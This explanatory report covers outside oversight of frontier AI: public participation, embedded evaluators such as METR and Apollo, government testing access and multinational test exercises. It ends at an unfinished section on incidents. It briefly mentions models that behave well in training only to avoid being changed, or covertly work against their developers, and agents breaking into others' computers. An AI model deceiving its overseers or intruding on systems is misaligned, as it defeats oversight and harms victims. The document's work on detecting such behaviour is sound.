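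In May 2023 OpenAI's non-profit offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments with democratic ways of deciding what rules AI should follow, and nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI said at the start that the results would not bind it, at least for the time being. In January 2024 it announced a new team to build on the grantees' work.

In August 2025 OpenAI published a survey of more than 1,000 people in several countries. The company compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI changed the document in some places where people disagreed with it, and kept its own position in others.

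These exercises gave the public some influence, but mostly over how a model should answer people, not over whether it was safe to release or how much testing it needed. Both companies shared a task but kept the power, in Selznick's distinction, because each decided what to do when the public disagreed with it. Neither claimed to have shared power, and it was reasonable to test new methods before relying on them. But more than three years after the first experiments, neither company has given the public a binding vote.

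Even a promise of a binding vote can give users little power. In 2009, after a dispute over its terms of service, Facebook said that users' votes on policy changes would bind it if at least 30% of active users took part. It had chosen a threshold that users were never likely to reach, and it kept the power to abolish the system. In December 2012, about 670,000 of its more than one billion users voted, a turnout below 0.1%. Of those who voted, 88% opposed a set of changes that included ending the votes, but Facebook made the changes anyway.

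### The review of 80 projects

Most other participation in AI also stops at consultation. The main evidence comes from a 2023 study by Fernando Delgado and colleagues, who reviewed 80 projects described in research articles and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle* reports that the vast majority of these projects consulted particular communities about narrow details of how to build a system.

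Delgado and colleagues asked why each project involved people, which decisions were open to them, who took part and by what method. The question about decisions is often the most revealing. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) point out in *Beyond Participatory AI* that participants often can't choose to stop the system altogether. For example, a project can run excellent workshops on how a welfare algorithm should rank applicants without asking applicants whether they want to be ranked by an algorithm.

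The sample consists of research projects, so it provides little direct evidence about frontier developers. However, it probably overstates how much influence people have over AI in general, because it includes only projects that set out to involve them.

The essay on the OECD's site adds a problem of timing. Communities usually take part while developers are designing a system and lose their role once it launches, even though the system keeps changing through new data, updated models and new uses. The essay's author belongs to a research team trying to avoid this in Malawi, where community councils are to oversee the data, updates and deployment of a voice-based system for reporting crises. Meetings require travel, translation and payments to participants, which cost more than the usual development budget for such a system. The author calls this an early experiment and doesn't yet know whether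 such councils can act fast enough in an emergency.

### Is more participation worth it?

If most participation is so shallow, one conclusion is that companies should offer more of it. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues against this in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022). He makes five objections to giving more people a direct part in more decisions about AI:

- The demand has weak grounds. People deserve a democratic say over institutions that coerce them, affect their whole lives or tie them into a system of cooperation, and AI doesn't create any of these conditions. A court that uses an algorithm, for example, was already coercive.
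- Participation duplicates the work of legislatures, regulators and other bodies that already govern AI.
- It takes time and money, and can be unfair to people who have little of either.
- The public can overlook moral problems, including harm to minorities.
- It is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to demand it.

Himmelreich wants to make the agencies and officials who carry out collective decisions more democratic, rather than keep adding participants. He doesn't oppose democratic control.

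Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that participation is expensive, and they want representative groups to take part rather than everyone being involved in everything. They answer the first objection by arguing that AI coerces people in a broader sense, because hospitals, banks and courts now rely on it so heavily that nobody can opt out. They also argue that harm doesn't come only from the surrounding society, since developers build values into a system when they decide, for example, what counts as fair.

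This reply supports giving the public some control over AI, but it doesn't show that people should help design AI. People can't opt out of the electricity grid either, and most countries regulate it without asking households to help design power stations. But Himmelreich's second objection is weaker for frontier AI than for most technology. Participation can't duplicate a regulator's work in countries where no regulator has power over releases, such as the United States.

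Maas and Moreno Inglés have a better argument about who controls participation, borrowed from philosophers who define domination as being subject to someone else's arbitrary will. A kind dictator still dominates his subjects, because nothing prevents him from becoming cruel. Similarly, a developer has given up no power, however well it treats participants, if it chooses whom to invite, which suggestions to accept and when to stop listening. They compare this kind of participation to voluntary ethics guidelines, which companies can drop when it suits them.

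Their remedy is to give participation "teeth" through the law. At present, the recitals of the EU's AI Act, the explanatory text at its start, suggest that companies involve stakeholders "when relevant" or "where appropriate". Maas and Moreno Inglés think a law could not sensibly list which groups every developer must consult, because a hospital system in one country may need different people from a similar system in another. They propose rules about the procedure instead:

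1. An independent person or body takes part in the design process and advises on whom to include.
2. The developer publishes what participants said and how it used their suggestions.
3. Participants can object if they think the developer misused or ignored their views.
4. Somebody independent checks the whole process.

For the exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI, these rules would mainly have added a right to object, because both companies already published a good deal about what people told them and what they did with it. The proposal doesn't specify what happens if an objection succeeds. Unless a regulator or court can then order the developer to reconsider, participants still depend on the developer's goodwill.

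The independent adviser also needs protection. If the developer hires the adviser and can decline to renew the contract, the adviser has a reason to recommend agreeable participants. A public body would have to appoint the adviser instead, which brings the proposal close to Himmelreich's preference for better public institutions. The remaining disagreement is whether those institutions should require developers to bring members of the public into the design process or do the job themselves.

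## Evaluating models before release

Third-party evaluators see more of an unreleased model than almost any other outsider. But like an independent adviser whom the developer hires, they depend on the developer, which usually decides whether to let them in, what to show them and whether to invite them back. Government institutes mostly depend on developers' consent too. In 2026 some evaluators gained much better access, while the British institute temporarily lost some of its access.

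### How METR came to assess Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests frontier models, has a team inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, committed Anthropic to giving evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge in full. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. In a post on the same day, which ETV Bharat reproduces, Amodei called the access "permanent".

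Anthropic also set the entry conditions in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company asks for expertise, including knowledge of how tests can mislead. For example, a model may behave well in training only to avoid being changed. It also wants evaluators to be independent, so they shouldn't own its shares or depend on it. A consumer group would usually lack the expertise and a rival developer the independence. A university laboratory might meet both conditions and still have no procedure for applying.

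METR had two other advantages, its history with Anthropic and its funding. It had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports, and for a 2025 review it received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no funding from AI companies and relies on donations from individuals, foundations and public bodies. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. An organisation with less funding would have to take the developer's money or stay out.

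By 15 October six METR employees had desks and computers at Anthropic and could use roughly the same internal systems as the company's risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still couldn't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Not seeing the architecture could matter. A person familiar with earlier evaluations told Reuters that what companies treat as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

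Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can object publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. These terms are better for evaluators than the ones they first faced. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

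Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers of access the company is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards, so an evaluator's rights can grow as it gains the developer's trust. Extending access gradually is a sensible way to protect secrets, but it also gives new evaluators a reason not to annoy the company.

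### OpenAI's pledge to do the same

Sam Altman replied to Amodei within a day, calling evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and writing that "we will do the same". OpenAI already had some experience of this, because METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, had each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents from 21 July to 11 August. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that staff accompanied both researchers on site, and that their OpenAI laptops never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it.

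On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers, and ask whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for good results.
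- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish what it finds.

Goodfire's role is therefore closer to a consultant's than an inspector's. The others have more independent tasks, but they get only the access each task needs, not an employee's general access. Apollo's team has six people and four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team negotiated a right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can tell whether it found no problem or did not get to look.

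NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) concludes that the pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he welcomes the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to run the pilot. He also notes that OpenAI presented it as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The accord's standard is much lower, since any outside auditor or evaluator meets it. The pilot may be a first step towards fuller access, but by late November OpenAI had not matched Anthropic.

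| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a narrow review | Only what Anthropic approves |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, without disclosing the redactions |
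| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour | Reports, and an account of the limits on its work |

### Can evaluators delay a release?

The rights that Anthropic and OpenAI have described for evaluators cover access and publication. The developer still decides when to release a model, and it doesn't have to wait for the evaluators to finish. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) likewise says that the safety of the company's models remains its own responsibility.

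Publication gives evaluators some indirect power. A company that knows METR is about to report a serious flaw has a good reason to fix it first. This works only if the report comes out early enough, which is presumably why METR, the day before Anthropic's announcement, proposed that developers should allow timely publication. It also asked for private interviews with staff, who may be franker when no manager is listening. Evaluators could also try to persuade the people who have power over a release, who would be the foundation's safety committee at OpenAI and the directors at Anthropic.

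Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. The comparison is partly right, because both learn things that an occasional visitor would miss. But a bank examiner works for a regulator with the legal power to order the bank to correct a problem, and the bank can't send the examiner away. METR has the advantage that it can tell the public about a problem, while examiners' findings about a particular bank usually stay confidential.

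Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check because Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. He wrote this in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings, so he underrates what METR can publish. But he is still right about revocation. Anthropic has promised permanent access, and METR has no regulator to enforce that promise. METR's main protection is that ending the arrangement would embarrass Anthropic, particularly if METR had just criticised it.

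### Voluntary agreements with government institutes

The British and American institutes also test unreleased models by agreement. In August 2024 the American institute, now CAISI, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In May 2026 CAISI added Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated the two older agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

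Developers have their own reasons to take part. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities through these tests. Governments also have classified knowledge that most private evaluators lack, and for tests that need it, a security clearance matters more than independence from the developer. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on tests of what its models know about nuclear weapons, because people without a clearance can't always tell which answers would be dangerous.

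The American government has gained much more influence than these agreements suggest. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary process in which companies would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order ruled out turning this process into a licensing regime, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. Later that month, before the process existed, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch.

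OpenAI agreed to the White House's request to limit its next model release. It had recently seen what could happen if it refused, as the government had just placed an export-control order on Anthropic, which responded by pulling its Mythos and Fable models (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). CAISI's agreements are voluntary, but the government behind CAISI can restrict exports and so has other ways to hurt a company that refuses. An institute in another country may sign a very similar agreement and get much less from it.

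By August the administration was also approving which organisations got early access to the most powerful models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, which relays a CNBC report. The companies had previously chosen these organisations themselves. The White House disputed the report, and Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes an official who said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts may describe the same request, since a company can be legally free to refuse and still think refusing is too risky.

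The administration planned to apply its security review only to closed models, which stay under their developers' control. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) contrasts these with the open models that Meta and Nvidia are developing. The choice is odd because an open model needs testing before release more than a closed model of the same capability does. A developer can withdraw a closed model if a later test finds a problem, but can't recover an open model once people have downloaded it.

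### The 17-day interruption in British access

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports a senior official's explanation that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The administration wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request.

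Earlier in September the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had written to a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said that the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, sees this as part of a pattern, since Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model within a month. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. De Zoete attributed such access to the institute's "trusted relationships" with developers.

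On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give Britain early access (relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* adds that the change followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The 17 days usually given for the interruption is the time between the two newspaper reports. Mythos 5.1 was unavailable before the first report, so the institute may have gone without some models for longer.

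The developers had not broken any agreement, and they may not have wanted to keep the institute out. The White House, which was not a party to the arrangement, asked them to, and the institute had no legal right to access. Its years of good work had earned it goodwill from the developers, but not from the White House. The British government got the access back through diplomacy, which it could do because it is a close ally with something to offer. A non-profit that lost access this way could not rely on diplomacy, and neither could a safety institute in a country that mattered less to Washington.

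Before the request became public, British committee chair Chi Onwurah had already asked whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient or was planning statutory requirements. Her question appears in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan dated 4 September. The letter was about OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face, but the question applies equally well to testing.

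A legal right to test models would have helped the institute only partly. If British law had required developers to submit models before selling them in the United Kingdom, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had a reason to refuse an informal American request, and the White House might not have made it. But a developer could avoid such a law by keeping a model off the British market. The law might not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had offered only to American organisations. If the United States issued a binding export order, the developer would have to break one country's law or leave the other's market.

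Cavanaugh and Camilleri, by contrast, think the institute should rely less on early access and instead help British evaluation companies grow. This would make the institute less vulnerable to another interruption, but it would not replace the lost access, because private British evaluators also need the developers' permission.

### Access required by law

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers apply to models on the EU market, so they are better suited to responding to a dangerous release than to testing every model beforehand.

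Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks before release. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched early and found no suitable evaluator. The code's example of such a search is a public call for applications, which gives evaluators the developer doesn't know a chance to apply. Neither Anthropic's tiers nor OpenAI's pilot seems to do this.

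American states have moved more slowly towards compulsory evaluation. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they involved third-party evaluators, so a developer that involved none can comply by saying so. In 2024 the state's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

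Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement, and Anthropic supported it. Unlike a pre-release test, an audit normally checks whether a company has followed its own procedures or the law, and it can take place long after a model's release. It can still reveal that a company skipped its planned tests, which an evaluator who receives only the finished model might miss.

Two Californian bills from 2025 would regulate who checks AI models. SB 813, as introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney, would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify models. The developer of a certified model could use the certificate as a defence in some injury lawsuits. The bill closely resembles Dean Ball's plan for private governance and has the same weakness, since a developer could look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would make AI auditors enrol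 with a state agency and give the public a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill, in its original form, would give any particular evaluator a right to enter a frontier company. California's legislature often rewrites bills heavily before passing them, so any final law could differ.

Amodei now wants more than these states have required. In June 2026 he called for compulsory third-party tests in four areas: cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he also wants a government agency to be able to block or withdraw models, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. If an evaluator reported bad results, the agency could then stop the release. OpenAI's proposal for testing by CAISI would leave the release decision with the developer.

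### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic's second large evaluation partner is the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation.

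Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate its models, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own condition that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company they evaluate. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion and could survive without Anthropic's fees. But it also sells clients advice on using AI, so a report that frightened them away from Claude could hurt its own business. Anthropic admits that the funding is unsatisfactory and says money from a shared pool or a government would be better. It pays Accenture itself because no such pool exists yet.

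METR avoids the financial problem but not the social one. In a report quoted by Gyges, METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for financial auditors. That may well be true, but such rules would also exclude many of the people best able to do the work, because the field is small and its members have often trained, worked or lived together.

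There is good experimental evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this for a random group of factories. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random, the auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

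The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much a payment pool would achieve alone. Random assignment would also be difficult in AI. Gujarat had many auditors who could measure smoke, but perhaps only a handful of organisations can assess whether a frontier model is deceiving its developers. Two of the four organisations OpenAI chose had already worked with it for a long time. Repeating some tests would be easier. A second evaluator could rerun part of METR's work at Anthropic, if Anthropic gave it the same access.

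Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of their tests and risk reports. Governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and ensure they had funding and access. This would address how evaluators are paid, but a developer could still choose the most sympathetic one on the approved list. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the UK's national accreditation service certify evaluators, which would leave developers with the same choice. If a regulator picked the evaluator for each model, developers could not choose a sympathetic one, but the regulator would override their judgement about whom they can trust with their secrets.

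The developers' worry about secrets has some basis. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator with employee-level access to several competing developers would be a much more attractive target, and would need security close to the developers' own. Smaller evaluators could seldom afford that from their own funds, so any pool that pays for tests would also have to pay for security. Otherwise, the same few organisations would keep getting the work.

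## Building common tests

An evaluator working alone can choose its own tasks and decide what counts as a failure. This is enough to judge one model, but other evaluators can't easily compare the result with their own. A common test fixes the tasks and scoring in advance so that different laboratories get comparable results. Writing one takes more contributors than a single evaluation does, because few organisations have all the languages, sector data and specialist knowledge it requires. Its users must also agree on what a score means.

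In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) tested two models in ten languages and found that literally translating the prompts wasn't enough. Some translated prompts, for example, kept their English names, and the mix of languages made them less useful as tests. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid outright refusals of harmful requests, which Vij and colleagues attribute to politeness. A scorer who didn't know this convention could mistake a polite refusal for compliance.

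Tests for a particular sector need people who know its rules. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents routine office work, such as handling refunds and preparing for new staff. Whether an agent had leaked information depended partly on who was entitled to see it, so the testers had to write specific criteria for each task.

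Even experts can disagree about a score. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of agents that raised the question of whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. An agent could also fail by leaking a password, refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, being unable to use its tools, so the pass rate mixed safety with competence. Baek and colleagues scored the two separately. They also counted how often an agent never got far enough to leak anything, because an incompetent agent can otherwise look safe.

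### The NIST consortium

NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, has tried to bring many of these contributors into one consortium. The consortium began work in January 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with about 200 members, and grew to more than 280. FedScoop reported that NIST had not published records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments, so outsiders can't tell what the members achieved.

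On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. The new scope includes promoting American AI technology as well as measurement. NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests that not much had been happening. Six task groups cover the following work:

- "zero drafts", which are early versions of testing standards that go to the private bodies that set standards
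- methods of labelling AI's risks and effects, for NIST's own assessment programme
- gaps and open questions in evaluation methods
- bias, leaks and faulty reasoning in language models, together with IARPA, a US intelligence research agency
- templates for documenting data, models and tests
- ways to measure AI risks relevant to chemical and biological security

NIST (2026) opened membership to any organisation that can contribute expertise, products, data or models. Applicants send a letter describing what they would bring, and NIST selects from the complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. There is no deadline, so the order of application may not matter much. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* adds that foreign organisations may apply but individuals may not, and that NIST screens every applicant under internal procedures. Each member signs a cooperative research agreement that names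 everyone who will take part on its behalf.

The member list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026 has 187 organisations, not counting duplicate entries for three universities. NIST doesn't sort them by type, so the figures below are approximate.

| Type of member | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 97 | OpenAI, Boeing, Citigroup, the tractor maker Deere |
| Universities and colleges | 41 | Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Genoa |
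| Industry and professional associations | 16 | Frontier Model Forum, National Retail Federation |
| Other non-profits | 31 | METR, RAND, National Fair Housing Alliance |
| Government bodies | 2 | The federal cybersecurity agency, the state of Kansas |

All six companies that signed the White House Accord belong to the consortium or have a subsidiary in it. Developers can therefore help write tests that others may later use on their models. About half a dozen members mainly represent the public or groups that AI might harm, including Black in AI, Queer in AI and the World Privacy Forum.

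The first members named by NIST (2024) included some similar organisations that are no longer on the list: the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the main American union federation), the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Latino civil-rights group UnidosUS. The current list has no trade union. AMD, Bank of America, Stanford and Princeton have gone too, and NIST gives no reasons, so these absences don't show that it removed the three groups for their views. Some former members may not have signed the amended agreement.

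### What consortium members can decide

Members seem to decide very little on their own. The consortium's new direction came from the White House's AI Action Plan, and existing members had to sign an amendment accepting it. Members can shape a draft standard in a task group, but a private standards body decides whether to adopt it, and a regulator or customer then decides whether to require it. NIST doesn't mention a vote for members at any of these stages.

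Members also give up some freedom to speak when they join. The amended agreement limits their public statements about the consortium to a standard paragraph, although they may repost NIST's own announcements. Before publishing something like an opinion article, they must send NIST the draft for clearance. This rule presumably applies only to articles about the consortium, but it would make it hard for a member to complain publicly that NIST had ignored its advice. The EU's advisory forum, by contrast, publishes its own annual report.

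### The Network's joint testing exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes, has published three joint exercises. Its *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first as a small proof of concept. The later two were larger, and their reports explain in detail who did what.

| Date | Participating institutes | What they tested | Main finding |
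| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led; other members gave unspecified input | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three existing tests, one of them in 14 languages | Much better results in English than in Yoruba or Swahili |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led; the other seven members contributed | Two open models in ten languages, plus cybersecurity tests | Safeguards usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English |
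| July 2025 | Singapore and the United Kingdom led; every other member except the United States contributed | Two AI agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, plus cybersecurity tests | One agent passed about 46% of tasks on average and the other about 23% |

For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Vij and colleagues report that safety in every language stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. Protection was weakest against attempts to bypass safeguards.

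The third exercise was harder to run because the institutes had to translate about 1,000 simulated tools as well as the tasks. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, but not for both agents. Seah and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences, since each agent attempted only 156 tasks per language, once each. They also tested whether other AI models could do the scoring. These models disagreed with human scorers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and the language, and were usually too lenient.

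### Who designed and ran the tests

A country's language was often enough to get its institute into an exercise, but not to give it a role in the design. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traced each institute's role through the published reports. In February 2025, Kenya's staff scored the Swahili answers and wrote the analysis. In July they also helped design part of the test, writing ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and provided the scoring guides, and the reports don't mention Kenya running a model in any exercise.

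Other countries that didn't lead the July exercise had more control. France brought an existing set of tasks for testing agents, ran the test on a different model and tried another way of instructing the automated judge. Australia and South Korea also ran their own tests. Money doesn't fully explain the difference, because the reports don't show Canada running a model in any exercise either. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that Kenya and Canada may have chosen these roles and the reports may leave out some of their work.

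The automated judges in the July exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. India has no seat in the Network, so no Indian institute could check the Telugu and Hindi results. Adan and colleagues note that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the scoring. That is a good reason to involve them earlier, but it doesn't show that excluding them caused the errors. In February, the automated judge's scores differed from human scores most often in Japanese, even though Japan helped lead that exercise.

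Researchers outside government can take part through a national institute. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names five outside organisations whose experts helped with the July exercise, including the Gradient Institute and a security company. These organisations took part without a seat in the Network, but they needed Australia's government to bring them in.

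### Does contributing bring a say over the results?

So far, contributors have gained little influence over how anyone uses the results. The exercises were meant to improve testing methods, and the reports don't show which model got which score. The Kenyan staff are credited as co-authors, but a regulator in Nairobi can't use the published report to tell which of the two models was safer in Swahili, or to press its developer for a fix.

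The contributors did benefit from the February exercise, because the prompts and scoring measures are public and both models are open. Anyone with enough computing power and staff can repeat the test or apply it to another model. Adan and colleagues argue that giving evaluators such as Kenya's institute more resources on the same terms wouldn't give them control. But resources may be most of what these evaluators lack to repeat this exercise. The argument is stronger for choosing what to test, because public data lets Kenya run its own version but doesn't let it change the harms that everyone else measures.

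Singapore and South Korea later tried a more equal arrangement, which Baek and colleagues described in June 2026. The two institutes designed 12 tasks together, and each ran them in a test environment it had built itself. None of the three agents they tested completed every task both correctly and safely. Each institute could compare its results with the other's instead of relying on a leader to run the tests. But both already had the necessary staff and equipment, so this arrangement alone wouldn't help an institute that lacked them.

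### Should entry depend on technical skill?

A technical entry requirement favours those who produce a test over those who benefit from it. Someone refused a home by an automated system may understand the harm well but have no data or model to offer NIST. Organisations with technical skills may also prefer to measure what they already know how to measure. Adan and colleagues propose that every participant in a joint exercise lead the work, including the scoring, on at least one category of harm or group of tasks, and get direct access to the models.

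NIST's condition is broader than this objection implies, because expertise alone is enough to meet it, as the New York Public Library does. The larger obstacle is probably sparing staff who can follow technical work for months, which is easier for a bank than for a tenants' group.

People's technical skill can also depend on whether they get the chance to use it. Adan and colleagues examined 12 evaluation projects concerning Africa. In one, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans of fetuses, while a team in Barcelona designed the study and analysed the data. The study needed only one ordinary graphics card, so expensive hardware can't explain the division of work. In another, the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI controlled an entire speech recognition study. A foundation grant paid for the study's 20 or so hours on high-end processors. allAfrica reports that Eswatini's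 standards authority and a partner, AICE Africa, plan to build a laboratory to test AI systems in African languages and conditions. If they build it, African countries will depend less on institutes elsewhere.

The usual objection is that open membership slows or dilutes measurement. The July 2025 exercise gives this some support. Sometimes a translator changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, and the tool failed. Scorers also interpreted borderline cases differently. Seah and colleagues say that uneven translation made the safety results less reliable. The NIST consortium's thin public record is weaker evidence, because the change of administration may have interrupted its work regardless of its size.

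But the participants in July were government institutes with technical staff, so a stricter entry condition wouldn't have prevented these problems. Seah and colleagues instead recommend more detailed translation instructions and early agreement on ambiguous tasks. More precise questions also help. Baek and colleagues asked whether an email disclosed any API keys (codes that give software access to a service) rather than "sensitive information". Two scorers are much more likely to agree on the question about API keys.

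It is reasonable to require technical skill of the people who run a test, but not of everyone who helps decide which harms it should cover or what counts as a failure. A tenants' group could help decide whether an agent should pass if it tells a landlord about an applicant's illness, even if nobody in the group could run the agent. NIST's zero drafts would be a good place to seek this kind of input, because scoring rules are easier to change before a standards body adopts them.

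## Responding to incidents

Government institutes can take months to agree on how to score a common test. When an AI agent breaks into somebody's computers, the owner needs to know much sooner, and the developer may be the only one who can find out what the agent was trying to do. The response has five stages, and an outsider who takes part in one may have no place in the next:

1. Detection: somebody notices the incident and works out which AI system caused it.
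2. Notification: whoever knows about it tells the victim, the authorities and perhaps the public.
3. Investigation: somebody establishes what happened and why.
4. Remedy: somebody repairs the damage, and may compensate the victim or punish the company.
5. Rule-making: a company or government changes its rules to prevent a repeat.

OpenAI's agents caused two unusually well-documented incidents in 2026. One victim caught the intruder on its own, while the other learned of the intrusion from an email OpenAI sent 83 days later.

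### The Hugging Face breach

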